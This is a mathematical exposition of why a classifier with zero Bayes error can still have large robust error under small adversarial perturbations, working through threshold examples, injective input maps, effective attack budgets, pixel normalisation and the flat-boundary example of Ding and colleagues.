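# Zero Bayes Error and Large Robust Error: The Role of Decision-Boundary Geometry

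## Clean error, robust error and the Bayes classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input. It can correctly label every clean input it receives but mislabel nearly all of them once an attacker shifts each coordinate by a tiny amount.

Machine-learning researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. The best-known are photographs that look unchanged to a person but that a neural network labels differently. Poor learning by the network is often part of the cause, but it cannot be all of it. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) described a classification problem with a classifier that is flawless on clean inputs and that small perturbations fool only occasionally. They then rearranged the inputs, keeping every label, so that the flawless classifier for the new arrangement fails under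 attack almost everywhere. Stating their result exactly requires an error for clean inputs, an error for attacked inputs, and a best possible classifier to compare others with.

### Clean error and Bayes error

An input x is a list of d numbers. For an image, these are pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1, so the input space, the set of all possible inputs, is the unit cube [0,1]^d. Each input comes with a label y from a finite set. The data distribution P is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), so it determines which inputs tend to occur and which labels go with them. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the example of coffee, where the inputs include acidity, price and roast level, and the label is a quality score. The distribution then depends on which coffees the buyer tends to try as well as on how they taste. The input does not determine the label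 if two tasters score the same brand differently, as they may.

The 0-1 loss charges a classifier h one point when h(x) differs from y and nothing when they agree. Its average over the data distribution is the clean error:

R(h) = P( h(x) ≠ y )

The Bayes error R* is the lowest clean error that any measurable function from inputs to labels can reach, including functions that no neural network could represent and that could not be learned from any amount of data. A classifier that reaches R* is called a Bayes classifier, written h*.

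With two labels, 0 and 1, finding one is easy on paper. Let η(x) be the probability that an input at x has label 1. The Bayes classifier outputs 1 where η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, so its chance of a mistake at x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). Averaging over inputs gives the formula that Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, states in slightly different notation:

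R* = E[ min( η(x), 1 − η(x) ) ]

If the label is 1 with probability 0.9 at every input, the Bayes error is 10 percent, and no classifier can do better. The Bayes error R* is zero exactly when η(x) equals 0 or 1 at every input outside a set of probability zero. The input then determines the label with probability one.

It does not mean that a trained network makes no mistakes. Training works from a finite sample and searches a limited family of functions, and Petersen and Zech bound what this can cost. Let h_S be the member of the family with the lowest error on the sample S. Then

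R(h_S) − R* ≤ 2G + A

where G is the largest gap, across the whole family, between a function's error on the sample and its clean error on the distribution, and A is the amount by which the family's best member falls short of the Bayes classifier. Both terms can be positive when R* is zero. The bound also takes for granted that training finds h_S, and gradient-based training need not. Ding and colleagues set these difficulties aside in their theory by assuming that the learning algorithm always arrives at h*. The assumption is unrealistic, but it has a use: any robust error that remains under it cannot come from poor learning.

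### The attacker's budget and robust error

An attacker replaces x with x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. The budget ε caps the size of δ, and size depends on the norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any one coordinate,

‖δ‖∞ = max over i of |δ_i|

so an attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε may move every coordinate by ε at the same time. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of δ, and an attacker with an l2 budget has to share it out among the coordinates.

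Experiments on images commonly use an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The denominator comes from 8-bit image files, in which a greyscale pixel takes one of 256 values, from 0 for black to 255 for white (*Feature Squeezing*, 2017). Dividing by 255 rescales these values to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each pixel move by up to eight brightness levels in either direction, so a pixel at level 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. In a colour image, the same limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values. Changes of less than one level are lost when the file is saved, so *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that a classifier should ignore them. Changes of eight levels survive saving, though on most photographs a viewer would struggle to see them.

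A perturbation that is small in each coordinate can be large overall, so a budget means little unless its norm is given. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 coordinates. If each moves by 8/255, the l2 length of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. RobustBench, the public leaderboard of attack-resistant networks analysed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), has a separate track for l2 attacks on the same images, with a budget of 0.5.

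Robust error is the probability that some perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer:

RR_ε(h) = P( there is a δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and h(x + δ) ≠ y )

The label y is the label of the original input. The attacker can always choose δ = 0, so robust error is never below clean error. The two are equal when ε = 0, and robust error never decreases as ε grows.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates adversarial training as choosing a network's parameters to minimise the average of the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. In practice, this means training the network on perturbed inputs found during training. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to find them. It repeatedly moves each coordinate a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the result back within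 the budget whenever it leaves.

### A threshold on the unit interval

In a simple one-dimensional example, x is uniform on [0,1] and the label is 1 when x is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The classifier h* that applies this rule makes no mistakes, so its clean error and the Bayes error are both 0.

Now give the attacker a budget of 0.1. An input at 0.45 has label 0, and the attacker can move it to 0.53, where h* outputs 1. An input at 0.70 has label 1, and the furthest the attacker can drag it towards the threshold is 0.60, where h* still outputs 1. In general, an input with label 0 is lost when x + ε exceeds 1/2, that is, when x lies above 1/2 − ε. An input with label 1 is lost when x − ε is no greater than 1/2, that is, when x is at most 1/2 + ε. The lost inputs fill the band from 1/2 − ε to 1/2 + ε, and because x is uniform the probability of the band is its width:

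RR_ε(h*) = 2ε, for ε up to 1/2

The robust error is 20 percent at ε = 0.1, where the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and about 6.3 percent at ε = 8/255.

None of the lost inputs has an uncertain label, and h* labels each of them correctly before the attack. They are lost only because they lie close to the threshold. (At 0.53 the output 1 is in fact correct for an input that starts there, and researchers dispute whether such a case should count as an error; robust error counts it, because the input started at 0.45 with label 0.)

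The definition counts an input as an error if there is a δ that causes a misclassification, even if most shifts don't. If the shift were instead random, uniform between −ε and ε, an input at distance t < ε from the threshold would cross it with probability (ε − t)/(2ε). An input just inside the edge of the band would therefore rarely cross, although an attacker can always make it cross. Averaging over all inputs gives an error of ε/2, which is 5 percent at ε = 0.1, a quarter of the robust error.

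### Three robust errors that are easy to confuse

"The robust error" of a classification problem can mean the robust error of the Bayes classifier, of the classifier that minimizes it, or of a particular trained network, and these three values can differ.

Ding and colleagues write RR* for RR_ε(h*), the robust error of the Bayes classifier. The star refers to the classifier under attack, the one with the lowest error on clean inputs, and does not mean that RR* is the minimum robust error.

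Even this quantity needs care, because a problem can have many Bayes classifiers. Frank points out that two classifiers which agree almost everywhere have the same clean error but may have different robust errors. Suppose, in the threshold example, we reverse the output of h* only at the inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Five single points have probability zero, so the clean error is still 0 and the altered rule is still a Bayes classifier. But with a budget of 0.1, every input is within reach of one of these points. For most inputs the output there is wrong, so the attacker moves them onto it. Inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 have label 1, which matches the new output at 0.5, but the attacker can move them to just below the threshold, where the output is 0. The robust error is therefore 100 percent. To speak of *the* Bayes classifier, we have to exclude such isolated exceptions and use the version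 with the plain boundary, which here is the single threshold at 1/2.

An adversarial Bayes classifier minimizes the robust error RR_ε(h) over all classifiers h. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general conditions under which one exists. Finding one is harder than finding h* because under attack the label at one point affects every input within ε of it, whereas on clean data one can choose the best label at each input separately. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) nevertheless derives lower bounds on the minimum robust error from the class distributions alone.

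An adversarial Bayes classifier may be useless on clean data. In the threshold example with the budget raised to 0.3, h* has a robust error of 60 percent. A classifier that always outputs 0 is wrong on half of the clean inputs, but no perturbation changes its output, so its robust error is also 50 percent.

A trained classifier has its own robust error. Suppose a learning algorithm with too little data places the threshold at 0.65. The resulting classifier mislabels clean inputs between 0.5 and 0.65, which gives a clean error of 15 percent. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can cause errors on all inputs from 0.5 to 0.75.

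| Robust error in the threshold example | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (threshold at 0.5) | 20% | 60% |
| Lowest of any classifier | 20% | 50% |
| Learned classifier (threshold at 0.65) | 25% | 60% |

The middle row gives the minimum robust error for any classifier, since the attacker can move inputs with opposite labels to a shared midpoint, where any output is wrong for one of them. The Bayes classifier attains this minimum at the smaller budget, but the learned classifier does not. At the larger budget, both exceed it by ten points.

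Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, split a classifier's robust error along these lines. They use an l2 budget, but the identity holds for any norm:

RR_ε(h) = R* + (lowest robust error − R*) + (RR_ε(h) − lowest robust error)

The first bracket is the error that the attack adds even when the distribution is fully known. The second is the extra error due to the particular classifier, which better training could in principle remove. For the learned threshold at budget 0.1, the sum is 0 + 20 + 5 = 25 percent.

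With real images, only the left-hand side can be measured directly. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a better search might find perturbations that the attack missed, so the reported robust error is a lower bound on the network's true robust error. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against a budget of eight brightness levels and measured a robust error of 50.0 percent with a 7-step PGD attack. The same network's measured robust error was 54.2 percent under a 20-step attack.

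Networks have improved much since then. Among the 98 that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which date from 2018 to 2024, the most robust has a clean error of 6.4 percent and a robust error of 24.72 percent under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best network in the same comparison that was trained without regard to attacks has a clean error of 0.5 percent. No classifier can beat the Bayes error, so the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 is probably at most about half a percent. Nearly all of the 24.72 percent must then lie in the two brackets, which are the increase in error that the attack makes unavoidable and the network's excess over the lowest possible robust error. The leaderboard gives only their sum, and separating them requires knowing the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach on those images.

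## Why an injective change of inputs keeps the Bayes error and changes the robust error

The lowest robust error that any classifier can reach on a set of images depends partly on how the images are stored. For example, halving the contrast of every CIFAR-10 photograph while keeping the labels loses no information, apart from rounding, because doubling the contrast restores each photograph. But it also halves the differences between photographs, so an attacker who can still change every pixel by up to eight brightness levels can cover twice as large a fraction of those differences.

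Halving the contrast is an injective map, meaning it never sends two different inputs to the same output. For any map T, the transformed distribution is the distribution of (T(x), y), where the input x and its label y are drawn from P. If T is injective, the transformed distribution has the same Bayes error as P, but its Bayes classifier can have almost any robust error between 0 and 1.

### Clean error: the classifier can undo the map

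Let h be a Bayes classifier for the original distribution. Because T is injective, every point u that T can produce comes from exactly one input, written T⁻¹(u). Ding and colleagues use this to build a classifier for the transformed inputs:

g*(u) = h( T⁻¹(u) )

When g* receives T(x), it recovers x and outputs h(x). It is therefore wrong on (T(x), y) exactly when h is wrong on (x, y), so

P( g*(T(x)) ≠ y ) = P( h(x) ≠ y ) = R*

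The Bayes error after the transformation is thus at most R*. If some classifier g had an error below R* on the transformed inputs, then x ↦ g(T(x)) would be a classifier for the original inputs that makes exactly the same mistakes, so its error would also be below R*. This is impossible because R* is the Bayes error of the original distribution. So the two Bayes errors are equal, and g* is a Bayes classifier for the transformed distribution.

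In the threshold example on [0,1], take T(x) = x². The new classifier compares √u with 1/2, so its threshold is at u = 1/4, and it still makes no mistakes.

T need not be continuous, but the proof requires T to be measurable, so that T(x) has a well-defined distribution, and T⁻¹ to be measurable, so that the error of g* has a well-defined probability. On the unit cube the second requirement follows from the first, because by a classical theorem an injective Borel map between Euclidean spaces sends Borel sets (those built from boxes by countably many unions and complements) to Borel sets. The set of all outputs of T is therefore also measurable, so g* can give any fixed label to points outside it. These points have probability zero and do not affect clean error, but their label matters once an attacker can reach them.

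Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) give a longer proof of the same invariance in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*. They write the Bayes error as an integral over the class densities and change variables, which cancels the factor by which T scales volume. Their proof requires densities and a differentiable T, which the composition argument does not.

Theisen and colleagues used this result to make synthetic versions of standard image collections with known Bayes errors, on which they could check how close trained classifiers came to the optimum. They trained normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks that turn samples from a simple distribution into realistic images. If the simple distribution consists of two equally likely Gaussian clouds with identity covariance and centres a distance of 2 apart, its Bayes error is 1 − Φ(1), or about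 15.9 percent. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The generated images have exactly the same Bayes error, however intricate the network. This method does not give the robust error of the images, because the network stretches some regions and squeezes others.

### Maps that merge inputs

Only the construction of g* used injectivity. The argument that no g can have an error below R* holds for every measurable map, so no such transformation of the inputs can lower the Bayes error. *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) states this for every loss function, including the 0-1 loss.

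A map that merges inputs can raise the Bayes error. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example x ↦ |x|, which can fold one class onto another. If x is uniform on [−1,1] and the label is the sign of x, the Bayes error is 0. After the map, each value of |x| is equally likely to come from a positive or a negative input, so the Bayes error rises to 1/2. If the label instead recorded whether |x| exceeds 1/2, the Bayes error would stay at 0 under the same map.

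Rounding behaves the same way. In the threshold example, rounding x to the nearest tenth sends every input between 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.5. Half of these inputs have label 0 and half have label 1, so any prediction at 0.5 is wrong half the time, and the Bayes error rises from 0 to 5 percent. Except at the single point 1/2, rounding down to a tenth merges only inputs with the same label, so the Bayes error stays at 0.

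Györfi and colleagues show that a map T preserves the lowest achievable expected loss, for every loss function, exactly when x carries no further information about the label once T(x) is known. Injective maps satisfy this condition because T(x) determines x. A weaker condition is enough for the 0-1 loss alone. Rimanic and colleagues point out that mapping each input to its most probable label keeps the Bayes error, even though it merges inputs whose label is nearly certain with inputs whose label is close to a coin toss.

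The invariance also applies only to the best classifier. A learner with a finite sample may do better in one set of coordinates than in another. Rimanic and colleagues studied nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the k closest training examples. Their bound on the excess error grows with the steepness of the function that recovers η(x), the probability of label 1, from the transformed input. An injective map that moves the two classes close together makes this function steep, so an input's neighbours predict its label less reliably. Distances therefore matter for learning even without an attacker. Their effect on the nearest-neighbour error shrinks as the sample grows, but they affect robust error even when the distribution is fully known.

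### Where the proof fails under attack

On clean inputs, g* sees exactly T(x), so T⁻¹ cancels T. Under attack it sees T(x) + δ, and its output is

h( T⁻¹( T(x) + δ ) )

The inverse no longer returns x, and in general it does not return x + δ either. As δ runs over the budget, the points T(x) + δ fill a ball around T(x), which for the l-infinity norm is a cube with sides of length 2ε. In the old coordinates the attacker can reach the preimage of that ball under T:

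N(x) = { x′ : ‖T(x′) − T(x)‖∞ ≤ ε }

N(x) contains x, but it need not be a cube or be centred on x, and its size can vary from one input to the next. If T covers the whole new input space, the robust error of g* on the transformed distribution equals the robust error of h on the original distribution against an attacker who may replace x with any point of N(x).

Awasthi and colleagues describe attacks through sets. If A is the set of inputs with output 1, they write A^ε for the set of inputs that the attacker can move into A. An input with label 0 counts as an error when it lies in A^ε. After the transformation, g* outputs 1 on T(A), so the enlarged set is T(A)^ε. Robust error would stay the same if enlarging A and then transforming it gave the same set as transforming A and then enlarging it. This holds when T preserves distances in the attacker's norm, as shifts and coordinate reflections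 do. A rotation preserves l2 distances but usually changes l-infinity distances, so it may leave robust error unchanged against an l2 attacker but increase it against an l-infinity attacker.

(Robust error also needs more care about measurability. Awasthi and colleagues note that A^ε can fail to be Borel measurable even when A is, and they solve the problem by working with a larger collection of sets, the universally measurable ones, which the enlargement never leaves. For thresholds and flat boundaries the difficulty does not arise.)

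The robust error stays the same if the attacker's neighbourhoods are transformed along with the data. Suppose the attacker may replace x with any point of a set U(x), and after the transformation may replace T(x) with any point of T(U(x)). Each point of T(U(x)) has the form T(x′) for some x′ in U(x), and g* labels it h(x′). An attack on T(x) therefore succeeds exactly when the corresponding attack on x does, so g* has the same robust error as h. As before, applying T first turns any classifier of the transformed inputs into a classifier of the original inputs with the same robust error, so the lowest robust error is also unchanged. The invariance of clean error is the special case in which U(x) contains only x, because T(U(x)) then contains only T(x).

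Measuring the change from u to v as ‖T⁻¹(v) − T⁻¹(u)‖ instead of ‖v − u‖ would keep the robust error fixed. The robust error changes in Ding and colleagues' setting because they transform the data but keep the attacker's norm and budget the same.

### The effective budget

The preimage is easy to describe when T treats each coordinate separately, so that coordinate i of T(x) is T_i(x_i) for some increasing function T_i. Changing the brightness curve of an image is a map of this kind. The attacker can move the new coordinate anywhere between T_i(x_i) − ε and T_i(x_i) + ε. Undoing T_i gives the range in the old coordinate, from

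T_i⁻¹( T_i(x_i) − ε ) to T_i⁻¹( T_i(x_i) + ε )

If the slope of T_i changes little over this range, the inverse stretches lengths by about one over the slope, and the range is roughly x_i ± ε_i, with

ε_i ≈ ε / T_i′(x_i)

This is the effective budget in coordinate i, the attacker's reach in the old units. It is ε/2 where T has slope 2 and 10ε where T has slope 1/10. These values are approximate, but if the slope lies between m and M throughout the range, the distance the attacker can cover in either direction is guaranteed to lie between ε/M and ε/m. Against an l2 attacker, the same rule turns the ball into an approximate ellipsoid with half-width ε_i in coordinate i.

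In one proof, Ding and colleagues map Gaussian inputs onto the unit cube by applying Φ to every coordinate. The slope of Φ is greatest at 0, where it equals 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. An l2 perturbation of size ε in the cube therefore corresponds to one of size at least ε√(2π), about 2.5ε, in the Gaussian coordinates. Near a Gaussian coordinate value of 2, where the slope is only 0.054, a small perturbation in the cube corresponds to one about 18 times as large. The proof uses the factor √(2π) to transfer a theorem about Gaussian distributions to the cube.

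For uniform scaling, T(x) = cx, the slope is c everywhere, so the rule is exact. A budget of ε after scaling is equivalent to a budget of ε/c before it, in any norm. The same holds for α(x − 0.5) + 0.5, which Ding and colleagues applied to images. It shrinks pixel values towards mid-grey when α is below 1. In the threshold example with α = 0.5, inputs fill the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, and a budget of 0.1 gives a robust error of 40 percent instead of 20 percent.

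Ding and colleagues scaled black-and-white images of handwritten digits by factors as mild as 0.821 and tested them at a budget of 0.3. In the original units that budget is 0.3/0.821, or about 0.365, which is still less than the 0.5 needed to move a black pixel halfway to white. Scaling also leaves room at the ends of the brightness range. Black is now at about 0.09, so an attacker confined to values between 0 and 1 can make a black pixel darker than black. In the original units, the permitted range is now about −0.11 to 1.11. Uniform scaling is equivalent to a change of budget only if the limits on pixel values scale as well.

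### The power map

A one-dimensional family of maps can take the robust error from near 0 to near 1 with the clean error at 0 throughout. Let x be uniform on [−1,1], let the label be the sign of x, and let

T(x) = sign(x) |x|^a

for some a > 0. T keeps the sign of every input and maps [−1,1] onto itself, so the Bayes classifier after the transformation still outputs the sign, and its error is 0 for every a.

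Write u = T(x). The attacker can carry u across 0 when |u| < ε. Since |u| = |x|^a, this means |x| < ε^(1/a). The value of |x| is uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability of this event is

RR_ε = ε^(1/a), for ε up to 1

With a = 1 the map does nothing, and the robust error is ε. (The threshold example had 2ε because its inputs filled an interval half as long.)

| Exponent a | Clean error | Robust error, budget 0.03 | Robust error, budget 0.1 |
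|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

T maps [−1,1] onto an interval of the same length, so its average slope is 1 for every a. If it stretches some inputs apart, it must squeeze others together. With a = 1/2, T stretches inputs apart around 0, where the labels change, and squeezes them together near −1 and 1, where the attacker has nothing to gain. With a = 3, it triples small distances at the ends of the interval and squeezes inputs together around the boundary, so that almost a third of them end up within 0.03 of it.

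The effective-budget rule works well far from the boundary but poorly near it. At x = 0.9 with a = 3, the slope is 2.43 and the rule gives 0.03/2.43, or about 0.012, which agrees with the exact range of 0.888 to 0.912. At x = 0.3, T(0.3) = 0.027, so the attacker can push it down to −0.003, which is −0.14 in the old coordinate. The exact range in that coordinate is −0.14 to 0.38, so the attacker can cross the boundary at 0. The slope at 0.3 is 0.27, and the rule gives a reach of only 0.11. It badly underestimates the reach toward the boundary because the slope falls to zero as x approaches 0.

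If the map is a uniform scaling, the change in robust error is only a change of units, and scaling the budget by the same factor removes it. For the cubic map, no single budget before the map is equivalent to a fixed budget after it. A budget of 0.03 after the map is equivalent to one of 0.31 before it when the threshold is at 0, but to one of about 0.04 when a classifier puts its threshold at 0.5 in the old coordinate.

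A jump can remove the attack altogether. Let

T(x) = x + g sign(x)

with g > 0, so that positive inputs move up by g and negative ones move down by g. The transformed inputs fill the intervals from −1 − g to −g and from g to 1 + g, with nothing in between except the single point 0. The classifier that outputs the sign now loses an input only if |x| + g < ε, which gives

RR_ε = ε − g if g is below ε, and 0 otherwise

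At a budget of 0.03, a gap with g = 0.01 lowers the robust error from 0.03 to 0.02, and g = 0.03 lowers it to 0. The slope of T is 1 at every input other than 0, so the local rule predicts no change. The added distance comes entirely from the jump at 0. The gap also spreads the inputs over a longer interval, but the robust error can still reach 0 without this. Dividing by 1 + g returns the inputs to [−1,1] and slightly increases the effective budget, and the robust error is then 0 once g reaches 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031.

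### Transforming the data or adding a layer

In all these examples the attacker acts after T. The new data distribution consists of the points T(x), and the attacker perturbs those points. Engineers also use T as the first layer of a model, a fixed computation applied to every input before the part that learns. The attacker then perturbs x, and T acts on the result. For a classifier g that follows T, the outputs under attack are

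data transformed: g( T(x) + δ )

T as first layer: g( T(x + δ) )

The threat changes only when the data are transformed. If T is instead the first layer of the model, the whole model x ↦ g(T(x)) is a classifier on the original inputs, and the attacker still perturbs those inputs. If g is the matching Bayes classifier g*, the inverse inside g* cancels the layer at every perturbed input, so the model is identical to h and has the same robust error. No choice of g can bring the robust error below the lowest value possible on the original distribution, since that value already accounts for every classifier.

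Applying the square-root map to the data before the attack lowers the robust error at budget 0.03 from 0.03 to 0.0009. For example, an input at 0.02 moves to 0.14, which is too far from the boundary for the attacker to push it across. Using the map as the model's first layer leaves the robust error at 0.03, because the attacker changes the input before the map acts. The attacker can shift 0.02 to −0.01, which the layer maps to −0.1, so the model outputs the wrong sign.

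A first layer may still be useful because it can change which classifier training finds, but it cannot be evidence that robust error depends on the data distribution. Ding and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. They treat each altered collection of images as a new distribution, train on it, and attack the altered images directly.

### Budgets for normalised pixels

Pixel normalisation is where the distinction most often causes trouble in practice. Many image networks subtract a fixed mean μ from each pixel value and divide by a fixed standard deviation σ:

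T(x) = (x − μ)/σ

The slope is 1/σ, so a budget of ε in pixel values is a budget of ε/σ in normalised values. With σ = 0.25, the usual 8/255 becomes about 0.125. If the attack code works on normalised inputs and someone enters 8/255 unconverted, the attacker gets only a quarter of the intended budget, or two brightness levels instead of eight. The reported robust error will usually be too low. In the threshold example, it would be 1.6 percent instead of 6.3 percent.

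When the three colour channels have different standard deviations, as they often do, each needs its own converted budget. The limits on pixel values also need converting. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the legal range from 0 to 1 becomes −2 to 2. The simplest safeguard is to treat normalisation as the model's first layer and attack the pixels themselves, so that neither the budget nor the limits need converting.

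That safeguard is almost unavoidable when the scale varies from image to image. For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues used per-image standardisation, which subtracts each image's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation. A change of 8/255 in one pixel becomes about 0.31 in standardised units if the image's standard deviation is 0.1, but about 0.10 if it is 0.3. The perturbation also shifts the mean and standard deviation, so these figures are approximate. The map is not injective either, because two images that differ only in brightness and contrast have the same standardised version.

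A network that begins by standardising each image receives the same input from a photograph and from a copy with half the contrast, unless the photograph is nearly uniform. It therefore labels both identically, and its clean error does not change. But an attacker who may change each pixel by up to eight intensity levels can change the standardised input twice as much for the copy, because standardisation magnifies the perturbation along with the image.

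## Two flat boundaries in the unit cube, worked in full

The power map changed the robust error by crowding inputs towards a fixed threshold or thinning them out around it. Crowding is not necessary. In the first example that Ding and colleagues give, the inputs fill the unit cube [0,1]^d evenly both before and after the map, and only the boundary between the labels moves. The example has two labelling rules for an input x drawn uniformly from the cube:

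first rule: y = 1 when x_1 > 1/2, and 0 otherwise

second rule: y = 1 when x_1 + … + x_d > d/2, and 0 otherwise

Under the first rule, a single coordinate decides the label, and under the second, all d coordinates count equally. Each rule is a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean inputs, so the Bayes error is 0 in both cases. Against an l-infinity attacker with budget ε, the paper gives a robust error of 2ε for the first Bayes classifier and at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) for the second. For any fixed ε > 0, this lower bound tends to 1 as d grows.

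Ding and colleagues go no further than these two formulas. The percentages below, the normal approximation, the intermediate boundaries, the explicit maps and the Gaussian example are worked out in this report unless a source is credited.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Both boundaries are hyperplanes of the form w·x = b, where w is a list of d weights and w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d. The first has w = (1, 0, …, 0) and b = 1/2. The second has w = (1, …, 1) and b = d/2.

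A perturbation δ changes w·x by w·δ. If no coordinate moves by more than ε, the term w_iδ_i is at most ε|w_i| in size, so

|w·δ| ≤ ε( |w_1| + … + |w_d| ) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum of absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is the l1 norm of w. The attacker reaches this limit by moving every coordinate the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, or the other way round to lower w·x. Crossing the boundary takes a change of |w·x − b|, so the smallest budget that brings x to the boundary is

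l-infinity distance = |w·x − b| / ‖w‖₁

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove the general version, in which the denominator for an attacker using the lp norm is ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an l2 budget, q = 2, which gives the perpendicular distance.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the l-infinity case geometrically, by growing a cube around x until it touches the hyperplane. A whole face of the cube touches the first boundary, but only a corner touches the second. A cube's corners are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are, or about 55 times as far for an image with 3,072 coordinates.

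### One coordinate against the sum

For the first boundary, ‖w‖₁ = 1, so the distance is |x_1 − 1/2| and the other d − 1 coordinates don't affect it. The robust error is therefore 2ε, as for the one-dimensional threshold. At ε = 8/255, this is 6.3 percent in any number of dimensions.

For the second boundary ‖w‖₁ = d. Dividing by d turns the sum into the average coordinate x̄:

l-infinity distance = |x_1 + … + x_d − d/2| / d = |x̄ − 1/2|

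An attacker who can raise every coordinate by ε can raise the average by ε, so the inputs that the classifier loses are those whose average lies within ε of 1/2:

RR_ε(h*) = P( |x̄ − 1/2| ≤ ε )

The average of many independent coordinates is rarely far from 1/2. The variance of one uniform coordinate is the integral of (x − 1/2)² over [0,1], which is 1/12, so the average of d of them has variance 1/(12d). Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity differs from its mean by ε or more with probability at most its variance divided by ε². Hence

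RR_ε(h*) ≥ 1 − 1/(12dε²)

With d = 3072 and ε = 8/255, the coordinate count and budget usual for CIFAR-10, the bound is 97.2 percent.

The published bound has 4 where this one has 12, and gives 91.7 percent. In their proof, Ding and colleagues take the variance of a coordinate to be 1/4, which is the variance of a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 and the largest possible for any variable on [0,1]. The published bound is therefore valid but loose. It also holds more generally than the paper claims, for independent coordinates with any distribution on [0,1] with mean 1/2. The looseness matters most in low dimensions. At a budget of 8/255, the published bound is positive only for d of about 255 or more, while the corrected one is positive from d = 85.

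The paper also mistakenly gives the first boundary as x_1 = 0. This is a face of the cube, so every input lies on one side of it. The labelling rule and the value 2ε both require x_1 = 1/2.

Chebyshev's inequality uses nothing about the average except its variance. By the central limit theorem the average is also close to normal, with standard deviation 1/√(12d), which gives a much sharper estimate:

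RR_ε(h*) ≈ 2Φ( ε√(12d) ) − 1

For d = 3072, √(12d) = 192, so the average has a standard deviation of 1/192, or about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels. The attacker can shift the average by eight levels, about six standard deviations, so only about 2 inputs in a billion are too far from the boundary for the attacker to push them across it.

Normal approximations can be unreliable that far out, but here an exact inequality supports the conclusion. For a uniform coordinate, the mean of exp(λ(x − 1/2)) is at most exp(λ²/24) for every λ, and the standard Chernoff argument turns this into

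P( |x̄ − 1/2| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−6dε²)

which is about 26 in a billion. Nor does it help much to confine the attacker to the cube. A coordinate within ε of the face it is heading for then can't move the full distance, which costs the attacker on average ε²/2 of the shift, and the survivors rise from about 2 to about 3 in a billion.

Even with a far smaller budget of one brightness level per coordinate, the attacker defeats the second classifier on 55 percent of inputs. For photographs of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a common size in machine learning, the attacker succeeds with the same budget on all but about one input in seven million.

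However, an image drawn uniformly from the cube looks like television static rather than a photograph. Each pixel is independent of its neighbours, and the calculation depends on that independence.

### A map that keeps the cube uniform

To connect the two rules, Ding and colleagues take an injective map T that sends the half of the cube where x_1 > 1/2 to the half where the sum exceeds d/2, and sends the remaining half to the remaining half. They correctly note in a footnote that such a map is easy to construct. But T must also carry the uniform distribution to itself, because the lower bound for the second rule assumes uniform inputs. Sending halves to halves does not guarantee this, since the power map does the same on its interval without keeping the inputs evenly spread.

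We can build such a map by choosing the new coordinates u_1, …, u_d in order, each as a quantile of its distribution given the earlier coordinates.

1. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the sum of d independent uniform numbers, and set s = F⁻¹(x_1). Since x_1 is uniform, s is distributed like such a sum. By symmetry F(d/2) = 1/2, so s exceeds d/2 exactly when x_1 exceeds 1/2.
2. Among points of the cube whose coordinates add up to s, the first coordinate has some distribution. Let u_1 be its x_2-quantile, the value it falls below with probability x_2.
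3. Choose u_2 in the same way from x_3, now among points with sum s and first coordinate u_1. Continue until x_d has fixed u_(d−1).
4. Set u_d to whatever remains of s.

Every step draws from the correct conditional distribution, so the point u = T(x) is uniform on the cube. The steps are also reversible. The sum of the u_i gives s and hence x_1, the position of u_1 within its conditional distribution gives x_2, and so on. Reversal fails only on a set of probability zero, for example at s = 0, where every u_i is 0 regardless of x_2, …, x_d.

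In two dimensions the map has a short formula. If x_1 ≤ 1/2, then

s = √(2x_1), u_1 = s x_2, u_2 = s(1 − x_2)

and if x_1 > 1/2, then

s = 2 − √(2(1 − x_1)), u_1 = s − 1 + (2 − s)x_2, u_2 = 1 − (2 − s)x_2

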